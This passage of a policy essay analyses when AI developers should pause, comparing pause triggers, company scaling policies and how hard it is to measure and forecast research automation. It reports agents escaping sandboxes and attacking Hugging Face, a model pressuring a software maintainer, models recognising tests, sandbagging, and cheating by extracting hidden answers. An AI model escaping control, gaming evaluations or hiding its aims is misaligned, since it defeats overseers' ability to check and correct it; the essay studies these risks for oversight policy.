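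If returns do not diminish, every month of pausing at a given stage is worth the same, so developers should spend all 21 months at the stage with the highest expected yield. A late pause would yield 84 units if it happened, and a certain pause at the middle stage would yield 42. Waiting for the late pause is therefore better only if the chance of achieving it is above one half. The chance would only need to be above one quarter if the alternative were a certain pause at the first stage, which would yield 21 units.

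### What the numbers stand for

Each assumption in the model corresponds to something that people could, at least in principle, find out:

| Assumption | Fact about the world |
|---|---|
| Yields of 1, 2 and 4 | How much more researchers achieve per month with later models |
| Progress grows with √*t* | How quickly researchers run out of good experiments during a pause |
| A total of 21 months | How much delay rivals, money and politics allow, and whether an early month really uses up a later one |
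| Months lost per pause | How long companies take to move staff, set up tests and prove that they have stopped |
| Progress adds up across stages | How much of what researchers learn about one model applies to its successors |
| Chance of the late pause | Whether someone recognises the last safe stopping point, and whether anyone can make developers stop there |

Some evidence suggests that later models are more useful to researchers, but nobody knows how much more, and the calculation depends on the square of that number. Start-up time is much easier to measure. Anthropic could record how many weeks the staff it is moving to safety work take to produce anything useful. If they take two weeks, even a six-month budget leaves room for two pauses. If they take two months, the company should use the six months for a single pause.

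## What should set off a pause

A rule for pausing must specify the trigger, who decides that it has occurred, what developers must stop, and what would let them resume. Existing proposals use six kinds of trigger: a date, an amount of computing power, a measured capability, the share or speed of AI research done by AI, an incident, and a developer's failure to show that a model is safe.

All six triggers can go wrong. They can start a pause when no model is dangerous, or miss a model that is. A developer may also avoid a trigger by building something equally dangerous that it does not cover.

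### Dates

The pause proposed in the 2023 open letter was to start immediately, which is the simplest date to set. One participant in that year's debate proposed a pause that would start two years later and last until governments agreed on a treaty.

If a pause is set to begin on a fixed date, nobody can dispute whether the date has arrived, and a date two years away gives diplomats a deadline. But whoever picks the date has to guess how capable models will be by then, which is harder if AI is speeding up its own development.

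### Computing power

Developers know roughly how much computing power a training run will use before they start it. A limit on computing power can therefore prevent a dangerous model from being trained, which no test of a finished model can do.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty of November 2025 sets such limits in FLOP, or floating-point operations, the arithmetic steps of training. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and post-training above 10²³. A new international agency would oversee runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. By outside estimates, GPT-4's training used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twenty times the limit. The treaty would therefore start a pause on the day it took effect, lasting until development could continue without catastrophic risk.

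A fixed limit on computing power weakens as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three each year, then after two years a training run at the limit would match a run nine times as large today. The draft therefore also restricts research that would advance AI in other ways.

Karnofsky cared more about how durable a limit on training runs would be than about the exact number. In *We're Not Ready*, he wrote that he would probably welcome a US law against training runs larger than the biggest of 2023, even with weak enforcement at first and no controls on hardware or post-training. He expected other countries to take the law as a sign that the threat was serious. But he would have considered a pause bad if it rested on patchily enforced executive orders that the next president was likely to overturn. He had little confidence in either judgement.

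### Measured capabilities

A capability trigger is based on what a model can do, however much computing power went into it. Some participants in the 2023 debate suggested testing whether a model could copy itself to other computers and keep running without human help. Regulators would require developers to stop improving capabilities once a model could do, for instance, 80% of the necessary subtasks with 80% reliability. Developers could resume once they had shown that the risk would not arise.

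Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, applied the same idea within one company. It defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level required. In the original wording, quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safeguards fell behind capabilities. Training could resume once the safeguards caught up.

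The promise had an exception from the beginning. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund write that the first version of the policy let the company loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that catastrophe was imminent. The second version widened the exception, letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if any rival was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protection.

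Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, removed the pause commitment. Karnofsky, who in 2023 had hoped such policies would build consensus for conditional pauses, led the work on the new version. The company argued that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. It also argued that a threshold that could force a pause gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed the threshold.

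The thresholds were also hard to apply. Anthropic (2026) described a "zone of ambiguity" for biological weapons. Its models passed most of the quick tests, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic adopted the stricter safeguards as a precaution. A company can tolerate adding a content filter on that basis, but it is much less likely to stop training because of an ambiguous result.

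Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still thought the change made it more likely that Anthropic would release a model with unacceptable risks, and feared that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. I think they are right on both counts, and even an unreliable promise gives employees and journalists something to hold a company to.

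### The share and speed of AI research done by AI

A trigger based on AI research is closer to the event that a single late pause is meant to precede. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect in July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) offers two ways to meet its threshold for automated research:

- The company's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, which means within a factor of five.
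- The company observes or expects AI capabilities to improve at double the previous rate, and the automation of research is plausibly a large part of the reason.

"Double" means as much progress in one year as two years would normally bring. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally improve threefold in a year, together they bring a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means an 81-fold gain, not 18-fold, because each year's improvement multiplies the last. Doubling researchers' output is a much weaker condition, since a shortage of chips, for example, can still hold progress back. The fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's employees estimated in March therefore did not by itself meet the threshold.

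OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in its April 2025 version, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, contain similar thresholds.

| Company | Threshold for automated research | What the company does then |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace its whole research staff, or progress doubles largely because of AI | Specified work on security, monitoring and alignment, but a delay only if it is clearly ahead |
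| OpenAI | An agent better than human research scientists, or a new generation of models in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for several months | Halts development until it has specified adequate safeguards |
| Google DeepMind | AI could automate any team at Google that works on improving AI, at a similar cost | Strengthens security and reviews the safety case before release or large-scale internal use |

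OpenAI's rule is the clearest instruction to stop, but its measure of speed could trigger very late. Three months at five times the normal speed would bring 15 months of ordinary progress before anyone could confirm that the threshold had been met. Anthropic's wording avoids some of this delay because the company can act on what it *expects*, but the trigger then depends on a forecast, which is easier to dispute.

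Anthropic's earlier policy also set a lower threshold at a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher. If a model reached it, the company would have had to explain how it had made the risks acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that threshold, but version 3.4 acknowledges that adding earlier or more easily measured thresholds with less demanding responses may be sensible.

The share of research done by AI could provide such an early threshold. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this share as one of three measures that would help the public follow AI development, and includes a snapshot of the company's own figures. The share is quicker to measure than a change in the rate of progress, but a high share doesn't necessarily mean much acceleration if people still do the slowest part of the work. Anthropic has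 not tied a pause to any particular share.

### What Anthropic's announcement required

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI had significantly sped up its internal research, but that it did not yet believe the pace had doubled. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

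On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended share prospectus that it had met its threshold for doubling the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that it based this on future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. In an assessment dated one day earlier, Anthropic had concluded that Claude Mythos 5.2 itself did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

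The declaration did not oblige Anthropic to pause. For this threshold, the policy lists work the company plans to do:

- pursue ambitious research projects on security against the best-resourced attackers
- keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for problems
- assess its models' alignment systematically, including by studying what happens inside them
- improve its own attempts to break its safeguards until they find more than its programme of paid outside testers does
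- publish reports on all this and have at least one independent expert party review them.

A separate commitment could require Anthropic to delay, but only if it has developed, or is about to develop, a model that crosses the threshold and if it has clear evidence that no competitor will do so soon. Anthropic would then delay development and deployment until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead.

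This commitment will rarely apply in a close race. Amodei puts the leading US companies only a few months apart, which makes it hard to find clear evidence of a long lead. Under the commitment, Anthropic could also resume because a rival had caught up, even if its own model was no safer. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the policy, make the final decision. The board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve a decision to proceed if it relies heavily on comparisons with rivals' risks.

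The six-week pretraining delay that Amodei announced 20 days later was therefore voluntary. The policy allows for such a delay because Anthropic also promises to "strongly consider" pausing in cases it does not list. The company plans to go further with a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

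The November declaration fits the company's claim that thresholds with serious consequences discourage honesty. Once crossing the threshold no longer meant a pause, Anthropic declared that it had crossed it, although no single model clearly had yet. But a company about to sell shares also has legal reasons to disclose risks early, so the declaration is weak evidence about the policy's effect. Anyone who wants an automatic pause at this threshold would have to decide whether the pause should have started in July, should have started in November, or should not have started yet.

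### Incidents

OpenAI has twice stopped training after its agents escaped their test environments. On 20 July 2026, it discovered that a group of its agents was attacking Hugging Face and moved to shut them down. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* that thousands of agents had escaped and hundreds had joined the attack. OpenAI paused training for two weeks in late July to improve its security and monitoring.

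Despite the improvements, on 20 September an agent that should have had access only to a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network controls and sent queries to a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped the affected training run. According to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026), the company then paused all other training and evaluation of its most capable models, along with any use of them that involved tools. It set no end date, but work could resume after the company had confirmed that the gap was closed and had deliberately tried to break the system again.

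The incident disproved an assumption behind OpenAI's argument that the training was safe, though the queries were not especially alarming. The argument had relied on the agent having no access to the live internet, and on monitoring to detect any successful attempt to gain it. A small incident can therefore justify a large pause if it shows that the developer has misunderstood how its safeguards work.

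In both cases OpenAI chose what to stop and when to restart, with no threshold published in advance. A pause triggered by an incident also depends on someone noticing the incident. Kahn reports that an outside research firm, Transluce AI, found evidence that an OpenAI agent may have tried to hack a cryptocurrency exchange on 19 and 20 September. After the Hugging Face attack became public, OpenAI had also acknowledged dozens of other unauthorised actions by its agents. If only a company's own reports can start a pause, companies that monitor their models less will pause less often.

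### Failure to show that a model is safe

All the triggers so far require evidence of danger, or at least of rapid progress, before developers stop. A rule can instead make stopping the default and require developers to justify each further step. Anthropic recommends something close to this for the whole industry. It says developers at the automated-research threshold should make a strong argument that, among other things, their models have no dangerous goals or are otherwise unlikely to cause a catastrophe on their own.

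Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, made a related proposal in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* on 30 November 2026. They want AI labs to agree on "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people" (quoted in Downes, 2026). Labs would have to show that they had sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people became more capable.

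They suggest measuring capability by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. A model gives a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. If it gave the *N* pieces of text that actually appeared the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, where *n* = *N*, its perplexity is

exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *N*).

A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If that probability rises to one in five, its perplexity falls to 5. Because perplexity falls as a model improves, a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity.

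Perplexity takes little compute to calculate and is hard to dispute if every lab uses the same unseen text and counts it the same way. But it may not reflect gains from post-training, better tools and more thinking time. A large group of agents can do things that one agent cannot, as the Hugging Face attack showed, even though every copy has the same perplexity. Perplexity also doesn't measure how a model compares with people, which is what the proposed limit is about.

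Altman and Brockman would tie the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do. This test is more useful because a developer could fail it even if the model's perplexity had barely changed. But as Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they do not state where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. Downes's view that the proposal amounts to having no limits is too harsh on the monitoring condition, but the proposal cannot make any lab pause until someone supplies the missing details.

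### How each trigger fails

| Trigger | False alarm | Dangerous model that trips nothing | Way around the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Progress has stalled when the day comes | A breakthrough arrives a year early | Finish the largest training run just before the deadline |
| Computing power | A huge run produces a mediocre model | A better algorithm needs far less computing power | Make the gains through many small experiments |
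| Measured capability | A model has memorised the test answers but cannot do the real task | Nobody has written a test for the danger | Train the model to do badly on the test |
| AI research | New chips cause the speedup, and AI gets the credit | A model sabotages its successor while research continues at the usual pace | Credit the speedup to chips or staff |
| Incident | A routine software fault looks like an escape | The first incident is the catastrophe | Monitor less and find fewer incidents |
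| Failure to show safety | A model is safe, but nobody can prove it | The model has distorted the evidence for its own safety | Choose a lenient reviewer |

Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that evidence about risk could be distorted. By the time a model meets the threshold for automated research, AI systems may be doing much of the work behind the risk assessment. Anthropic therefore calls for very high standards of evidence. Independent reviewers can help, but only if they can check what the model did without relying on the AI systems' work.

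If any one of several triggers can start a pause, a dangerous model is more likely to set one off, and developers trying to avoid a pause have to evade all of them. But each extra trigger adds false alarms. If developers pause only when two triggers are met, they will have fewer false alarms but miss more of the dangerous models.

### Triggers for one pause and for many

A false alarm does much more harm when developers plan to pause only once. Suppose, as an invented example, that they build 20 models, only the last is dangerous, and a test has an independent 10% chance of wrongly flagging each safe model. The chance of at least one false alarm before the last model is 86%. Developers who had set aside six months for a single pause would probably have used it on a safe model. Developers who pause briefly after every model, and add two weeks whenever the test flags one, would lose about four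 extra weeks on average to false alarms.

Requiring a second, independent test with the same error rate would cut the chance of an early false alarm to 17%. But if each test flags a dangerous model 90% of the time, both would flag it only 81% of the time. A single late pause therefore needs a trigger that rarely raises false alarms and rarely misses a dangerous model, and such a trigger may not exist.

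The speed of AI research is the best candidate for a trigger because it shows fairly directly how close transformative AI is. Developers would have to set the threshold well below the point of danger, since measuring progress and stopping work both take time. They could reduce false alarms by pausing only if they also lacked a strong argument for safety. A date or a fixed amount of computing power is a poor trigger for a late pause because neither reliably tracks how close transformative AI is.

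For repeated short pauses, a simple trigger matters more than a well-aimed one, because a short pause that reveals no problems does little harm. Every new frontier model could trigger a wait, as in Anthropic's 14-day experiment. A developer could also stop after a fixed increase in computing power. Anthropic's 2023 policy required new tests at every fourfold increase in effective computing power, a measure that also counts improvements in algorithms. A thousandfold increase would contain about five such steps.

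Incidents don't follow either schedule, so a developer that finds its agents attacking another company should stop immediately, even if it has already used its planned pauses. OpenAI needed two such stops in less than three months. Any plan for dividing up a pause budget, including a plan for a single late pause, should therefore keep some of the budget in reserve.

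## Recognising the last model before transformative AI

A trigger for a single late pause must go off while the last model before transformative AI is still the newest one. Setting it requires measuring how capable the current model is, predicting the next model's capability before anyone trains it, and knowing how capable a model must be to transform the world. An error in any of these puts the pause at the wrong time.

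### Measuring the present model

The research organisation Epoch AI combines the results of many benchmarks, or standard tests, into a single scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released its first reasoning models. Thirteen models set records between then and June 2026, one every seven or eight weeks, with an average gain of about 2 points.

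Epoch's 90% confidence intervals for recent models are about 6 points wide, which is more than the usual gap between one record and the next. In June, for example, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 and took the record from GPT-5.5 Pro, which had 161.7, but their intervals overlap almost completely. The index is useful for following a trend over a year, but often not for telling which of two new models is stronger.

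Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, doubts that the size of such a gain means much. One degree Celsius is always the same amount of warming, but no measure of AI capability has a fixed unit like this. A higher score is decent evidence that a model is better, but not of how much better. The step to transformative AI could therefore look like any other step on a chart of scores.

The answer also depends on which tasks evaluators choose. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced a popular measure, the 50% time horizon, which is the time people typically need for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. In November 2026, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving quickly on tasks whose answers a computer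 can check, but they were weaker at judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the results useful.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that Epoch found a similar gap when it tried six models on tasks from its own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, although two of them lead its index. Current models may be close to automating AI research if coding is what holds it back, but they may be much further away if choosing the right experiment matters more.

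Some tests have also become too easy. Once models get nearly every answer right, a test can't distinguish a strong model from a much stronger one. Wunan quotes a reader of an Anthropic report who noticed that all the company's tests of AI research ability were close to that point, and so did little to rule out a dramatic acceleration. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

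Outsiders have the added problem of seeing only released models. Fist and Khan noted that Epoch's index showed no recent speedup as of August 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone are consistent with Anthropic's Mythos being a single jump and the pace otherwise staying the same. The acceleration becomes clear only when the chart includes the company's unreleased models.

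### Models that recognise tests

Evaluators also need to know how a model will behave when nobody is testing it. Suppose a model takes a harmful action 10% of the time in ordinary use but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises 80% of tests, evaluators will see harmful actions in 2% of tests. If its successor behaves the same way but recognises 95% of tests, they will see harmful actions in 0.5% and may wrongly conclude that the new model is safer.

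The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, has met this problem in practice. In a July 2026 test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (October 2026) reports that when the institute later replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often but said more often that they were in a test. It is therefore unclear how much of the improvement would carry over to ordinary use. Test recognition cannot fully explain the attacks, though, because telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less.

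METR (2026) had a similar concern when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work. METR considered the risk low, according to a summary by PulseAugur, but worried that the model's awareness of tests had weakened the alignment assessment and that some bad behaviour had gone unnoticed.

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute found that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee. One reason is that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out reasoning that evaluators could check for signs of cheating or deliberate underperformance. Evaluators may therefore understand the last model before transformative AI less well than they understood its predecessors.

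### Predicting the next model

A new model can be months ahead of the trend, as one was in November 2026. On the 9th, Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Epoch scored it at 174, five points above the previous record. Growth of 14 points a year from June's record would have produced a score of about 168 by then, so the model arrived roughly five months early. About a week later, Epoch reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had nearly the same score.

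The forecaster Benjamin Todd had already considered what such a jump might mean when Anthropic's earlier Mythos model beat the trend. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, warned that a single data point should barely change anyone's estimate of the trend. He suggested several explanations:

- Anthropic had been behind on the index and was catching up.
- It had increased its training compute by an unusual amount, which it could not keep doing.
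- Models were learning general skills for working as agents, so progress on tests of those skills would keep accelerating.
- AI was making Anthropic's researchers so productive that they could work three times as fast.

Todd doubted the last explanation at the time. Catching up cannot explain November's record, because Anthropic already held the record in June. The similar score from a second company makes a measurement error less likely. The remaining explanations lead to very different forecasts. After a one-off increase in compute, progress should return towards the old trend, while faster research should bring more jumps.

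The record of past forecasts is not encouraging. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Todd scored 18 months of predictions and found that almost everyone had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters, who have an excellent record of predicting world events, did worst, along with the general public. AI experts did better but still expected too little progress, while company leaders expected slightly too much. Todd himself had expected models to reach 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

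Forecasters could correct for this by expecting faster progress, but the company leaders' errors show that this can go too far. The correction also does little to help forecasters choose between trends. Fist and Khan reported that time horizons double every seven months, Newsroom America gives four months, and *METR Time Horizons* gives 3.5 months but considers a return to seven by the end of 2026. If transformative AI needed a horizon 32 times as long as today's (an invented figure), it would be 35 months away at the slowest of these rates and about 18 at the fastest.

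Forecasts of research automation have the same problem. By Anthropic's estimate, Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models, so it could be wrong in ways that are hard for people to notice. Even if it is right, two data points are too few to establish the shape of the growth curve. Assuming the February share was 1%, straight-line growth would bring it to 90% around the end of 2027, while S-shaped (logistic) growth would do so in early 2027, about ten months sooner. Todd's extrapolation, which Mowshowitz quotes, has Claude leading the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly doing nearly all of it by the end of that year.

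### How much AI is already speeding up research

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4.

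METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on the central question.

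The overall pace of progress is also a late signal of automation. Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, explains why in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). Progress comes from both better software and more computing power, so if AI speeds up only the software, software progress has to more than double before total progress doubles. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so software progress increases less than their working speed. In her simple model, it grows with the square root of that speed.

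The next table applies this model on the assumption that software and computing power normally contribute equally to progress.

| Speed of researchers | Speed of software progress | Speed of overall progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times normal | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| 4 times normal | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| 9 times normal | 3 times | 2 times |
| 25 times normal | 5 times | 3 times |

AI could therefore double researchers' speed before anyone could confidently detect a change in the overall pace. By the time the pace had doubled, researchers would be working nine times as fast. Cotra estimates that this multiple is now around ten, because improvements get harder to find as people use up the easy ones.

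More direct measures of researchers' speed give earlier warnings but are less reliable. Cotra cites Anthropic staff who informally reported a twelvefold gain, but METR (2026) had found in May that the company's earlier staff survey provided little evidence about risk, partly because the sample was small and the questions were too coarse. Anthropic reported that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the real gain.

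People with the same information still disagree about what it means. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private version of Anthropic's August risk report was less certain than the public one that AI had not yet doubled the pace of research. Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup just below two, and the company found it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the report's leading indicators and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

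Google DeepMind's accounts differ even more. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) says the company reported in October that its own AI progress had not sped up significantly. Its internal capability index had risen steadily, and people still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. The company attributed an unusually high score for its Gemini 4 Argon model to more computing power and organisational investment. But in late November, The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reported that the lab's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, had called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains.

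Both accounts could be true if AI became much more useful in those few weeks, or if Kavukcuoglu was using the term loosely. But an official deciding whether to start a late pause would have concluded from the October account that there was still time, and from the November one that there might be very little.

### Where the dangerous level lies

Even with perfect measurements and forecasts of capability, it would still be unclear what level is too high. Nobody has seen a transformative AI system, and the companies' own thresholds for automated research differ. Full automation of research is the natural landmark, but METR criticised Anthropic's February report for overlooking the possibility that research could accelerate substantially before then.

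The level also depends on facts about research that no test of a model can reveal. In a 2023 talk at Anthropic, Davidson gave a toy example in which a single AI researcher takes three months to write three papers, which together double the efficiency of its own software. Two copies can then run on the same chips. If the next doubling takes four papers, the two copies finish in two months and progress speeds up. If it takes eight papers, they need four months and progress slows down. The original AI researcher is equally capable in both cases, but it is much more likely to transform the world if progress speeds up.

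Davidson cited data on image-recognition software that put the real world close to the border between these cases, slightly on the accelerating side. He stressed that the data were noisy and might not apply to general AI. A shortage of computing power for experiments could also slow progress. He described an extreme version of that view, in which no amount of AI labour could make progress more than two or three times as fast. The doubling at Anthropic would then already be near the limit. In Cotra's simplest extrapolation, by contrast, the acceleration compounds until it produces superintelligence within a year.

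When progress is gradual, trends predict the next model more reliably, but the dangerous level is harder to locate because no model stands out. If thirteen small steps lead from a useful assistant to an automated researcher, people can reasonably disagree about which step was decisive. However, choosing the wrong one of two similar models does little harm.

Sudden progress produces a clear boundary, but people may recognise it only after crossing it, because the last model before the jump looks much like its predecessor. If each doubling in Davidson's example takes a third more papers than the last, the first four take 3, 2, 1.3 and 0.9 months. Evaluators who needed two months to study each version would fall behind after the second.

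A company might cross the dangerous level without a new model, by running many more copies of one that evaluators had already approved. Peter Wildeford, a policy researcher quoted by Mowshowitz, estimates that AI companies run their models with roughly 10,000 times as much computing power as is available to the public.

### Six months of error

To see how much these uncertainties matter, suppose forecasters estimate when the first transformative system will arrive if nobody pauses, and their error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of six months. The true date then has about a two-thirds chance of falling within six months of their estimate. Suppose also that a new frontier model arrives every two months, so the last model before transformative AI is the newest one for only two months.

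The true date then has about a 13% chance of falling within one month of the estimate. Developers who aim for the most likely two-month period will therefore pause with the right model about one time in eight. Otherwise they are equally likely to pause too early or too late.

If pausing too late is much worse than pausing too early, they should start before the estimated date. To be 90% sure of pausing in time, they have to start nearly eight months, or about four models, before that date. To be 99% sure, they have to start 14 months, or seven models, before it. The next table shows how the 90% rule changes with the size of the error.

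| Standard deviation of the estimate | Chance that the true date is within a month of it | Start needed for 90% confidence | Models too early, if the estimate is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 26% | 3.8 months before | About 2 |
| 6 months | 13% | 7.7 months before | About 4 |
| 12 months | 7% | 15.4 months before | About 8 |
| 24 months | 3% | 30.8 months before | About 15 |

Six months is probably optimistic, because forecasts for research automation alone range from 2027 in Todd's extrapolation to 2032 in the simple METR forecast that Fist and Khan cite.

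Better tests of the present model would reduce the error only slightly. At 14 points a year, the uncertainty in an Epoch score corresponds to a standard deviation of about a month and a half. Suppose that predicting future progress adds an independent error of three months and locating the dangerous level adds one of five, both figures invented for illustration. Together, the three errors have a standard deviation of six months. Measuring the present model perfectly would reduce that to 5.8 months, while halving the error about the dangerous level would reduce it to 4.2.

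### Whether a rough warning is enough

A supporter of a single late pause can reply that a model from eight months before transformative AI may be nearly as useful to alignment researchers as the last one, so nobody needs to identify the last one exactly. Developers could start the pause when several rough signs appeared together, such as a doubling in the pace of research and a high share of research led by AI. They could also update their estimate after each new model instead of relying on one forecast.

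A late pause could be valuable even if it is mistimed, which is a good reply to the claim that it is impossible to time. If the value of a month of alignment research doubled with each year of AI progress, a pause 7.7 months early would be worth about 64% as much as one at the last moment. That could still be far better than a pause in 2023. Updating the estimate of when transformative AI will arrive also helps, although faster research leaves less time between warnings.

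But pausing on a rough warning loses much of the appeal of a *single* pause. In the six-month example, developers who follow the 90% rule have an even chance of facing about four or more new models after they pause. If they have used their whole pause budget, they must build all of those models, including the decisive one, without another pause. If they wait for a clearer sign instead, they are more likely to miss the chance to pause before transformative AI.

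The pause could last until researchers know how to build the later models safely, but that might take much longer than a few months. If the total pause time is fixed, a short series of pauses near the end would be better than a single late pause, with part of the time used when the warning comes and the rest kept for the models that follow.

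## Whether a pause can build the capacity to evaluate

A single late pause depends on evaluators who can tell when transformative AI is only a few models away. If evaluators need a long stretch of uninterrupted work to learn this, developers may have to pause early to make a well-timed late pause possible. But people usually favour a single late pause because they think there is no time for an early one.

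This circularity is a serious problem only if evaluators are short of time. If they lack money, someone can pay them while development continues. If they lack access to a company's records, stopping its training runs will not give them that access. And if nobody knows how to detect a model that hides its aims, a pause gives researchers more time to look for a method, but they may not find one.

### What evaluators are short of

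| What evaluators need | What is scarcest | What a pause adds directly |
|---|---|---|
| Validated tests | Understanding, then time | Months in which the newest model stays the newest |
| Trained staff | Experienced people | Little, unless companies lend researchers |
| Access to models and training records | Companies' permission | Nothing, unless resuming depends on it |
| Computing power | Money | Chips that would otherwise be training models |
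| Legal authority | Political agreement | Perhaps a deadline for legislators |

Evaluators validate a test by trying it on cases where they already know the answer. Few such cases exist for dangerous aims, and the UK AI Security Institute's *Investigating models for misalignment* described tests for signs of misalignment as "still nascent" in November 2025. The institute has since compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly on a test. Researchers can make such comparisons on existing models, so they need good ideas more than a pause.

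Time matters because models become too capable for existing tests to measure reliably. In November 2025, METR estimated that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, with a plausible range of 75 to 350 minutes. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol seven months later, the model cheated more often than any public model it had tested with the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR estimated a time horizon of about 11 hours if it counted cheating as failure, 71 hours if it discarded those attempts, and more than 270 hours if it counted them as successes. METR did not trust any of these figures, so it used the long-term trend and other scores from OpenAI to judge that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

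Timing a person on a 270-hour task even once takes nearly seven working weeks. Suppose a team needs six months to build a set of such tasks, and models' time horizons double every four months. When the set is ready, models will be able to do tasks 2.8 times as long as when the team started. The clearest way a pause helps evaluators is by letting them catch up, provided the pause also stops the post-training that would keep improving the model.

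The shortage of staff is harder to fix in a few months. METR's detailed study of research speed at Anthropic took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny. Funding is growing quickly: METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, and Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. But an evaluator who needs a year of training will not be ready by the end of a six-month pause. A company could lend capability researchers whose work had stopped, but many would own shares in it. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company they assess.

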